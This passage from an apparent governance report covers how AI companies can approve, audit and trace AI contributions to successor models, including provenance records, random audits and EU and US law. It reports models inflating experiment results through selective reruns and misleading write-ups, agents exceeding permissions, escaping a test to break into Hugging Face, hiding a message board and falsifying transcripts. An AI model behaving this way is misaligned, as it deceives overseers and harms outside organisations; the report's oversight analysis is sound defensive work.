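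The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic put "ASL 4", its name for a stricter level of safeguards, in the title, and began the survey by telling staff that their answers were a main input on whether to rule that level out or in. It labelled the key table as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording a minor problem and the coarse answers a significant one.

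Five of the 16 respondents first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. These explanations may well be true, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But if some respondents misread the question in each direction, following up on only the worrying answers corrects errors that overstate the model's abilities but not those that understate them.

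One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR said this wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. It also objected that the argument covered only full automation, even though AI that carried out all the research under human direction might speed up progress enormously.

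METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. An approver deciding on a model's first internal deployment has no record of public use to make up for weak evidence in the file.

### Better surveys, and an alternative

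More careful wording would fix only some of this. METR recommends letting people answer with any percentage, surveying more of them in neutral language, and reporting how long each had used the model. But people also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 trial, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. For its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

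Part of the trouble is that "productivity" has several meanings. Redwood Research distinguishes four, all of which a survey could report as "4x":

- how much faster staff would have to work without AI to do equally well
- how many times larger the company would have to be
- how much longer last week's tasks would have taken
- how much of the work AI does

The third can be high even if AI adds little value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, and report a huge speedup on something that was never worth two days of work. METR therefore prefers to ask about the value of the work, and suggests asking managers or staff who study productivity. At a minimum, an approval file that cites a survey should include the exact question and all the answers, before and after any follow-up.

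An experiment can measure speedup without relying on people's guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The pilot covered one task with a clear score, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI.

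### Models that oversold their experiments

A model's report on its own experiment has a different weakness, which Epoch AI encountered in a test called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which measured whether a model could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one AI chip running for 125 days, and no internet access. They had to devise an idea, implement it, analyse the results and keep improving on a strong existing method.

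On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups by Fable 5 and Sol made their results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a good score. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs with a useless method will typically score about 1.5 points above average. According to the transcripts, both models knew that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints"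 (saved copies of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up left them out.

Both also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so an approver who checked each sentence for errors would not have caught the problem. The evidence was in the transcripts and the list of runs.

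Newer models did better on the task but were no more open about how they did it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO, which was probably in its training data. It did not credit SDPO, although it had searched the code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main innovation.

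Epoch could not tell how much the models were cheating deliberately and how much they were confused. An approver doesn't need to settle this. A method that does nothing mostly wastes computing power, but a model that reruns a safety test until it gets a good result could help get a dangerous successor deployed.

### Raw records and human-checked samples

Replacing AI-written reports with human-written ones would not prevent selective rechecking. People at Anthropic rechecked five unwelcome answers, and Epoch's models did another run when scores were unwelcome, but both accepted the welcome results. The models went much further because they knew they were inflating their scores. Still, an approver who saw only the final summary would have struggled to detect the selection in either case.

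The file approvers receive should link to the raw records, including the agent's full transcript, every survey answer and every score. The list of training runs should come from the software that schedules jobs on the company's chips, because a model may leave out runs that make its method look bad. If the write-up covers four runs and the scheduler shows 40, the approver should ask about the other 36.

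Few approvers will have time to read the transcripts, so somebody needs to check a sample for them. Software can choose part of the sample at random, which stops the team from picking the best examples, and a sceptical colleague can choose the rest by looking for problems. Checking 150 transcripts at two minutes each takes five hours, which is too long for a small bug fix but very little for a training run that will last months.

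Whoever checks an AI agent's research should know the subject. In two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. The working code might have impressed someone who didn't know the subject.

AI-written summaries are still useful as an index to thousands of pages, and a second model may notice things that people miss. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's own risk assessment, which is reasonable as an extra check. But Clymer and colleagues advise against relying on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it, and after Epoch's results, a company would need a strong one. Each important claim in a summary should link to the record behind it, and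 the file should show which claims a person has checked.

### A one-page file for the faster grader

This is how a file for the hypothetical grader might look, with invented details where the case has none so far.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | Use the new grader in the next reinforcement learning run, about ten million attempts. |
| What the AI did | An engineer asked for a faster grader. The agent rewrote it in 300 actions and decided on its own to read only each attempt's closing summary. Prompt and code attached. |
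| Model and known faults | Internal coding model, version of 2 November, in use for four weeks. It sometimes cheats to raise its score. |
| What people checked | The engineer read all the new code (40 minutes). A colleague from another team read 150 random attempts, found three bad scores, and then read all 20 disagreements (six hours in total). |
| Expected gains | Grading takes a quarter of the time. The team expects no new abilities. |
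| Test results | The graders agree on 980 of 1,000 attempts. In the other 20, the new one gave full marks to a model that reported a test it had never run. Small models made false reports on 12 of 1,000 tasks after training with the old grader and 41 after training with the new one. Three training runs per grader, all included. |
| Open incidents | In October an agent edited a log on the same cluster; cause unknown. Monitoring caught 16 of 20 planted faults in last month's exercise. |
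| Dissent, in the objector's words | "This teaches the model that it can lie about its tests. We would reward about 200,000 false reports." Team's reply: a 2% error rate is worth the time saved. |
| How to undo it | Before the run: restore the old grader, ten minutes. After it starts: return to the copy saved before the change and repeat the training since then. Deleting bad attempts afterwards would not be enough. |
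| Raw records | All 1,000 attempts with both scores, the agent's transcript, and the scheduler's list of runs. |
| File complete | Research lead, 3 December, 10:15 |
| Decision | Refused by the safety officer, 3 December, 15:40. The team may apply again with a grader that reads the full record. |

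## Detecting contributions that bypassed approval

A safety officer refused the faster grader on 3 December. Suppose the reinforcement learning run starts a week later with that grader in it. Perhaps the engineer merged the code before the decision and forgot to remove it, or an agent copied it from another project. The grader works quickly and never crashes, so nobody will notice it by watching the run. The company can find the grader only by comparing the run's components with what people approved.

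### Four kinds of bypass

Staff sometimes skip the procedure, usually out of haste or confusion. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and omitted some basic techniques from other rounds. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal. Such lapses are the easiest to find, since anyone can compare the dates and documents with the policy.

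Work can also reach a successor in pieces, each too small to need approval. This often happens innocently, because engineers learn to make small changes that are easier to review. Suppose a change to a grader needs approval only if it alters more than 1% of the scores, and six edits in a row alter 0.4% each. None of them needs approval, though the last version may score about 2.4% of attempts differently from the first. The company should compare each edit with the last version that a person approved, not with the previous edit. The third edit would then go over the limit.

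AI-generated material may arrive through channels that nobody thinks of as AI contributions. For example, a contractor might use a chatbot to write practice problems, or an engineer might download a public dataset that a model wrote. The paperwork looks normal because it includes an invoice or a licence. But a model can pass on traits through the data it generates, and the approvers don't know which model was involved or what flaws it had.

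Finally, agents act outside their permissions. OpenAI describes an internal agent that noticed a missing resource and began logging in to other machines assigned to the same person. It then tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. When OpenAI replayed old cases to test a new monitor, this was one of the low-severity actions the monitor missed, although it caught considerably more than the previous safeguards had. An agent acting this way could edit a grader it had no permission to change, and the employee who assigned the task might still honestly report that everyone had followed the procedure.

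### Comparing independent records

In reconciliation, bookkeepers check a company's ledger against the bank's statement, which works because the bank keeps its own records. An AI company can do the same with at least five records.

| Record | What keeps it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and refused requests | The approval system | Refused work that turns up in a run |
| Computing jobs | The scheduler that assigns chips | Jobs with no approval |
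| Code and data provenance | The build and storage systems | Files that changed after approval, or have no known origin |
| Agent identities | The service that issues credentials | Accounts with no owner, and agents at work outside their permission |
| Inputs of the finished model | The software that loads material into training | Anything missing from the other records |

An auditor should start from the model's inputs and trace each one back to an approval. Starting from the approvals can confirm that approved work took place, but it won't reveal work that has no approval. That check is still worth doing occasionally, because an approval with no matching input may mean the team did something else instead.

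The records also have to be independent. If the scheduler fails to record 2% of unapproved jobs, the storage system fails to record 5%, and the failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of unapproved jobs are missing from both records. That calculation no longer holds if one administrator account can edit both. Different teams should therefore run the two systems, and no agent should be able to edit either record.

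AI work is in some ways easier to check than human work. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, and that a company can monitor agents continuously, which people would not accept for themselves.

### What a signature proves

Software companies already have a standard for part of this. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is meant to stop anyone from tampering with software between the programmer and the customer. In the SolarWinds attack, for instance, intruders got into the system that assembled the company's software and added malicious code during each build. A reviewer who read the original source code would have found nothing wrong.

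The standard relies on signed provenance. A provenance record identifies a file by its digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, which changes if anyone alters a single character. It also lists the system that built the file, the build process and the main inputs. A companion record for source code lists who made each change, when, and which checks were in force. The system that stores the code has to create this record at the time of the change, so nobody can make up a false history later.

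Who signs the record matters a great deal. At the lowest build level, a record exists, but anyone could forge it. At the next level, the build system signs the record. At the highest current level, users' build instructions can't access the signing key, and one build can't interfere with another. Programmers therefore never vouch for their own files. By the same logic, the agent that wrote the faster grader should not be able to write or sign the record of the grader's origin.

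The record helps only if somebody checks it. The checker confirms that the signature is genuine, the digest matches the file, a trusted system built the file, and the source and settings are as expected. The check can happen when a file enters a shared store, when someone fetches it, or continuously afterwards. For a successor model, the best time is when the training run loads the file, because the run can still reject it. A check a month later may find the same problem, but only after the file has changed the model's parameters.

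The refused grader would pass all these checks. Its signature would prove that the company's build system produced exactly this file from code submitted by a particular account, but not that anyone with authority had agreed to use the file in training. SLSA's highest source level requires two trusted people to agree to each change, but they agree only to add the code to the codebase. The specification also lists reviewers who approve changes without looking at them as a threat it does not address.

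The standard lets organisations add their own properties to a source record, which a company could use to close much of this gap. It could add an approval number, signed by the approval system and tied to both the file's digest and the run. The run would then reject any file without one. If somebody edited the file after approval, the digest would change and the approval would no longer apply.

SLSA treats source code as the beginning of the chain and assumes that people wrote or reviewed it. For a successor model, the chain should start earlier, with the version of the model that wrote the code and the prompt it received. Anthropic's non-binding security plans of October 2024 included using frameworks such as SLSA and requiring provenance data for software packages. Those plans were meant to protect the company's systems from attackers, so they would not necessarily have covered which model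 wrote a grader.

### One thousand training inputs

In a hypothetical comparison, the software that loads material into a run lists 1,000 inputs, including datasets, environments, graders and code packages. A program looks up each input's digest in the approval system and finds a current approval or standing permission for 940 of them and no match for the other 60.

| Unmatched inputs | What had happened | What the company does |
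|---|---|---|
| 28 | Someone fixed spelling or formatting after approval | Approves the new versions together |
| 14 | The approval was filed under another version's digest | Corrects the record |
| 8 | A standing permission had expired | Renews it or removes the input |
| 5 | A contractor supplied data without stating whether a model wrote it | Leaves the data out until the contractor answers |
| 3 | Someone changed the substance after approval | Sends the changes back to the approver |
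| 2 | Nobody had approved them | Removes them and investigates |

One of the last two is the faster grader. Only the contractor's five files lack valid signatures, so checking signatures alone would have missed the grader.

Most of the 60 cases are clerical problems. At half an hour each, the list takes 30 hours to review, and after 40 harmless cases the reviewer will be inclined to approve the rest without checking them carefully. Software should first filter out the formatting changes. The reviewer should then start with the cases that involve graders and safety tests.

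The 940 matches also need checking. Suppose an auditor picks 100 of them at random and finds two where the approval was for something else, such as a permission for kernel changes attached to a dataset. The best estimate is that about 19 of the 940 have the same problem, but with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 66. The matches may contain more unapproved work than the 60 inputs that looked suspicious.

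### Computing jobs and agent identities

Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the approved jobs add up to 6.9 million, 300,000 are unexplained. Idle chips, repairs and crashed jobs may account for nearly all of that. But 300,000 chip-hours would also be enough for a hundred attempts to invent a training method on the budget that Epoch AI gave each model. The auditor therefore needs a list of individual jobs that shows who or what started each one, which model it used and where the output went.

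Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they divide their computing power between activities, which they consider relatively straightforward. Tracking could show that a category of research had doubled without anyone deciding that it should. It is also a sensible defence against agents that start unauthorised training runs, a risk that worried Clymer and his co-authors. But it would not detect the faster grader, because rewriting the grader took hardly any computing power. Only the code and data records would show that change.

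To connect a job or a file with an approval, the company also has to know which agent was responsible. The simplest way is to give each agent its own credential for one approved task and have it expire with the permission. If a hundred agents share a credential, the log may show that one of them changed a file but not which one, so the company can't tell whether that agent had permission to make the change. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared a credential until early July 2026, when OpenAI removed it from new work.

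### The July 2026 incident

The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. They also ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

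Agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared server on 12 May. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and accessing the internet against the rules. But when responders dealt with a failure of the same server in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, 12 days after they had regained internet access and almost ten weeks after the first message.

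OpenAI's internal alert on 19 July contained no sign of a link to Hugging Face. Comparing the two companies' records revealed the connection. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

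On 26 June, agents created two accounts with administrator powers on the shared server. Responders found evidence of an unauthorised account on 5 July, after the server had failed. A much simpler check, comparing OpenAI's administrator accounts with approved requests every night, would probably have found both accounts by 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

The agents' own records were useful but unreliable. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts on their third visit, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

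Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may be about different records, but either way a company should not rely on an agent's transcript alone to establish what the agent did.

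The incident matters for successor models because unapproved material had already got into a model. The model behind most of the break-in had trained while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced some of its agents' use of improvised channels. No list of approved inputs would have included the message board, because nobody intended it as an input. Such a list is complete only if a run can't reach anything outside it.

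### Following a suspect model's work

Once a company distrusts a model, it needs to find everything the model contributed to, as OpenAI's training guidelines recommend. Even finding every copy of the model can be difficult. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind the break-in was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped all training and use of models derived from the main one. On 29 July, staff found another saved version still in occasional use.

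A model's output can also remain in storage after the model is no longer in use. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. A search for datasets that the earlier model had officially produced would have missed this material. The company also has to list the places where a suspect model could write files and find out which other models have since read those files.

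Tracing a model's influence through several generations requires nearly complete records. If a company records 95% of the links between a model's output and its later uses, it has a full record for about 86% of chains with three links (0.95³) and only about 60% of chains with ten. SLSA does not solve this, because a file's rating covers how that file was built but not how its dependencies were built. The designers chose this so that a company could start with its riskiest software without waiting for every supplier. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but with successor models the fault often began in an earlier link.

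When records are missing, investigators have to study the model and its training data. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. An ablation can provide evidence that a dataset caused a fault even if nobody knows who made the dataset. But it requires retraining the model, so it is practical only when investigators have narrowed the search to a few suspect datasets.

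### Judging from the text or code alone

If a file has no record, an auditor might try to tell from the file itself whether AI wrote it. OpenAI released a tool for this in January 2023. In the company's own tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because it was inaccurate.

Suppose a company buys 1,000 documents that are supposed to be human-written, but AI wrote 50 of them. A tool with those error rates would flag 13 of the 50, along with about 86 of the 950 that people wrote. Only about one flag in eight would be correct, and 37 AI-written documents would go undetected.

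Later tools did much better on prose. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) described a detector that caught more than 90% of text from ChatGPT and similar models while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text. At those rates it would find at least 45 of the 50 documents and probably accuse nobody unfairly. Code is harder, perhaps because there are fewer sensible ways to write it. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh and colleagues, 2024) found that the existing detectors it tested performed too poorly for practical use. All these tests used models that are now years out of date, so the error rates may not apply to text or code from a 2026 model.

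Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be of little use on a company's own code. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so an auditor learns almost nothing from finding that AI wrote a particular file. The auditor needs to know which model wrote it, on whose instructions, and whether anyone approved the result, and can't learn any of that from the code. Detectors are more useful for material that comes from outside the company. If a tool flags a third of a contractor's supposedly human-written problems, the company has a good reason to ask how the contractor produced them, but not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

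### Second signatures and random audits

Multi-party authorization means that no one can complete a sensitive step alone. In its 2024 security plans, Anthropic intended to apply it to model weights, the files that contain a model's parameters. Staff would have to give a reason and get another employee's approval, and their access would be temporary. A company could protect its approval records the same way. SLSA recommends that an organisation log any removal from a code repository's history and require the administrator to get at least one other trusted person's agreement first.

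SLSA's two-person rule requires both parties to be human. This matters when engineers direct agents, because an engineer and an agent that follows the engineer's instructions are in effect one party. The standard lets an organisation skip review for a trusted robot, such as one that moves code between repositories, but only if no individual can change the robot's identity or code alone. An AI agent that does whatever its user asks is a poor candidate for this exemption.

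Someone may also switch the rule off for an afternoon to deal with an emergency. SLSA then treats the control as starting afresh, and the months of good practice before the gap don't count towards the code added during it. Auditors should look at that code first.

Part of an audit should be random, so that nobody can predict which work it will cover. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a month and 20 of them bypass approval. An auditor who checks 300 changes at random has about a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

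The auditor can do better by concentrating on sensitive components. If 500 of the changes affected graders, safety tests or monitoring, and those 500 included 10 of the 20 bypasses, checking 150 of them gives about a 97% chance of finding at least one bypass. The other 150 checks should still go to the remaining 9,500 changes. They have only about a 15% chance of finding any of the other 10 bypasses, but they are the auditor's only way to catch a bypass in a sensitive component that nobody has identified as sensitive.

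For each change in the sample, the auditor should also ask whether the approver actually reviewed it. If someone approved 900 lines of grading code 40 seconds after opening them, the records will match, but the code still needs a proper review. The other checks don't detect approval without reading, and requiring a signature or a second signer doesn't prevent it.

### Reports from staff

Records can't show that a manager told a team to start the run and get approval afterwards, but a colleague who was in the room can report it. In February 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting departures from the Responsible Scaling Policy to add more ways to report, and it published the new version in March. Being able to ask informally is valuable because an engineer who sees an unfamiliar grader in a run may not know whether anyone approved it, and shouldn't have to accuse anyone to find out.

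AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, analysed Anthropic's published reporting policy. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service called NAVEX, and the policy also seems to cover research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models. But it applies only to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies.

This leaves a gap for successor models. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require anyone to approve an AI-written grader, so using one without approval would not normally violate it. An employee could probably report the missing approval under the reporting policy only if a Risk Report had described the approval step as one of the company's protections. A company that adopts approval rules for AI contributions should therefore name them in its reporting policy.

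Someone also has to act on what staff report. The New York Times reported, in an article listed by the AI Incident Database, that OpenAI ignored employees who warned that it wasn't doing enough about security. A team there saw the message board in May, seven weeks before the break-in. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, a run already pauses if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and the same rule could apply to employees' warnings. If an employee reports that a run contains unapproved work and nobody outside the team responds within a day, the run would pause until somebody does.

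## Outside reviewers and legal duties

If a company pauses a run because an employee reported unapproved work, it can restart the run without outside approval. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none of these laws requires a developer to get permission before using one model to help build the next. They mostly require companies to document how they handle risk and to report serious incidents to officials.

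| Text | Internal use | Incidents | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework that covers it, and send the state summaries of risk assessments | Report within 15 days | Documentation and notice |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Report within 72 hours | Documentation and notice |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Disputed | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Documentation and notice; the Commission can restrict sales afterwards |
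| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Continue only if the company itself finds the risk acceptable | Report within days, depending on the harm | The company's own approval, then notice |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this as a recurring duty, and the default interval is three months. According to the Legislature's digest, the summaries are exempt from public records requests, so officials may learn more than the public does, but they have no power to refuse anything based on what they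 learn.

SB 53 requires a company to explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". This is the closest American law comes to an approval point for work on successors. But the law sets no standard for the review, so a company could comply by writing that one manager decides. As a California State Assembly (2025) analysis explains, developers only have to say whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

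The framework binds the company that wrote it, since each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. If a company's framework said that a safety officer must approve every AI-written grader, ignoring the officer would be illegal. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to write as little as possible in their frameworks. The fine is small compared with the cost of a pretraining run, which might be a billion dollars, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

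SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, so the law's rules on internal use may not cover them.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text much closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents and added an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

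Incident reporting is useful only if the definition of an incident covers the right events. Most of California's categories require a death or an injury, but one applies without either when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that falsified their logs in July 2026 might meet this definition. The faster grader in the hypothetical case would not be reportable under it, because the agent that wrote the grader deceived nobody.

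The deadlines also run from when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. New York's rule, had it been in force, would have required a report by 23 July, and California's would have required one by 4 August if the incident qualified. Neither rule would have counted the 12 days it took OpenAI to make the connection, so a company with poor monitoring gets longer to report.

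### The EU's Act and its Code

The EU's strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin when its large pretraining run starts, so a developer's duty to assess and reduce risk can begin many months before release.

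*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission (2025), offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a company that signs may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company must set measurable risk tiers in advance and leave a safety margin for problems such as weak tests and safeguards that fail.

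The company itself decides whether to proceed. It must describe in its framework whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, affects that decision. It seems the company can meet this requirement by stating that outside input has no effect.

The Code addresses successor models directly, unlike the two American laws. Before releasing a model, the company sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which must describe how the model has been used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report also outlines how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. An official who read several of these reports in order could begin to trace which models helped build later ones.

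But the report is due at release, so if model A spends a year writing training data for model B and is never released to the public, the Code may never require a report on A. The company also has to attach only five random samples from each relevant test, though the AI Office can ask for more. If a fault affects 2% of attempts, as in the grader case, five samples have less than a 10% chance of including a faulty attempt (1 − 0.98⁵).

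The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the example of a two-day deadline for incidents that affect critical infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. The Act counts an incident as serious only if serious harm has happened. This leaves a large gap for anyone trying to learn from near misses, because a model that escaped and was caught before it did any damage could fall outside the definition.

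The Commission has substantial powers to act after the fact. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A ban on selling a model in Europe would hurt the developer, but it would not stop the developer from using that model in California to train the next one.

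### Whether research is exempt

The AI Act may not cover models that are still inside the company. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) conclude that the Act does not cover testing. If they are right, a company could let an unreleased model escape from a test without breaching any duty under the Act.

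*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, makes the fullest case for the opposite view. It argues that a model needs tools, permissions and access to code to be useful for research, and that these make it part of an AI system. Under the Act, a developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a coding agent becomes subject to the Act when the company gives it to staff in the EU, even if no customer has access to it.

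The remaining exemption, Article 2(6), covers models and systems built specifically, and then used, "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo stresses the word "sole", since a general-purpose model has many purposes. The Act also seems to distinguish scientific research from research aimed at a product. It defines neither, so the memorandum borrows from the EU's law on chemicals, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and scaling up production counts as product research. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be exempt, but using a model to improve the training of a commercial successor would not.

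One weak point is that nobody has said what the equivalent of a tonne is for computing power. Another is that a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The words "in the Union" might also let a company avoid the obligations by keeping a model and its results in America. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, Freshfields, a law firm, lists internal use that is essential to a product among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market.

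So much depends on whether an agent that writes a successor's graders is essential to the successor. The company could argue that its engineers might have written the graders instead, which is plausible if AI writes a tenth of the code but weak if it writes more than 80%.

The broad reading is more convincing for this kind of daily work than for the tests that went wrong in the summer. Pistillo accepts that testing before internal deployment probably falls outside the Act, and calls the whole matter an open question. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues only that unreleased models may be covered. Andrš adds that the question matters because OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

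### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission may soon have to take a position. According to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests in October 2026 for information about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

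*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. One argument for this is that a model on sale in Europe has been subject to the Act since its pretraining began, so its developer is responsible for what happened during development. That argument would not apply to a model the company never sells.

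Even a fine might establish only that companies have to assess the risks of internal research, and still leave them to decide whether those risks are acceptable.

### What outside reviewers can see

For now, most outside review depends on what a company agrees to show. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a good example of what such review can achieve. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and relied little on the company's safeguards or alignment training. An argument based on limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable, so it is a poor basis for approving a successor.

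METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a description of what a monitor misses could help an attacker. But the episode shows why it matters that a reviewer can see the private version and say publicly which way it changed the conclusion.

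METR could not have refused anything, because the mid-July models had already been in use for three months when it published. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve the choice of reviewers, but that does not make reviews happen any earlier.

In September 2026, OpenAI offered to let auditors check its safety cases during training, which could help them find problems earlier. If an auditor found a faulty grader at step 1,000 of a 10,000-step run, OpenAI would have to repeat a tenth of the run, rather than possibly all of it if the fault were found at the end. Early access is thus in the company's interest, at least when the auditor is right. So far, however, it is only an offer, and it would not give auditors a veto.

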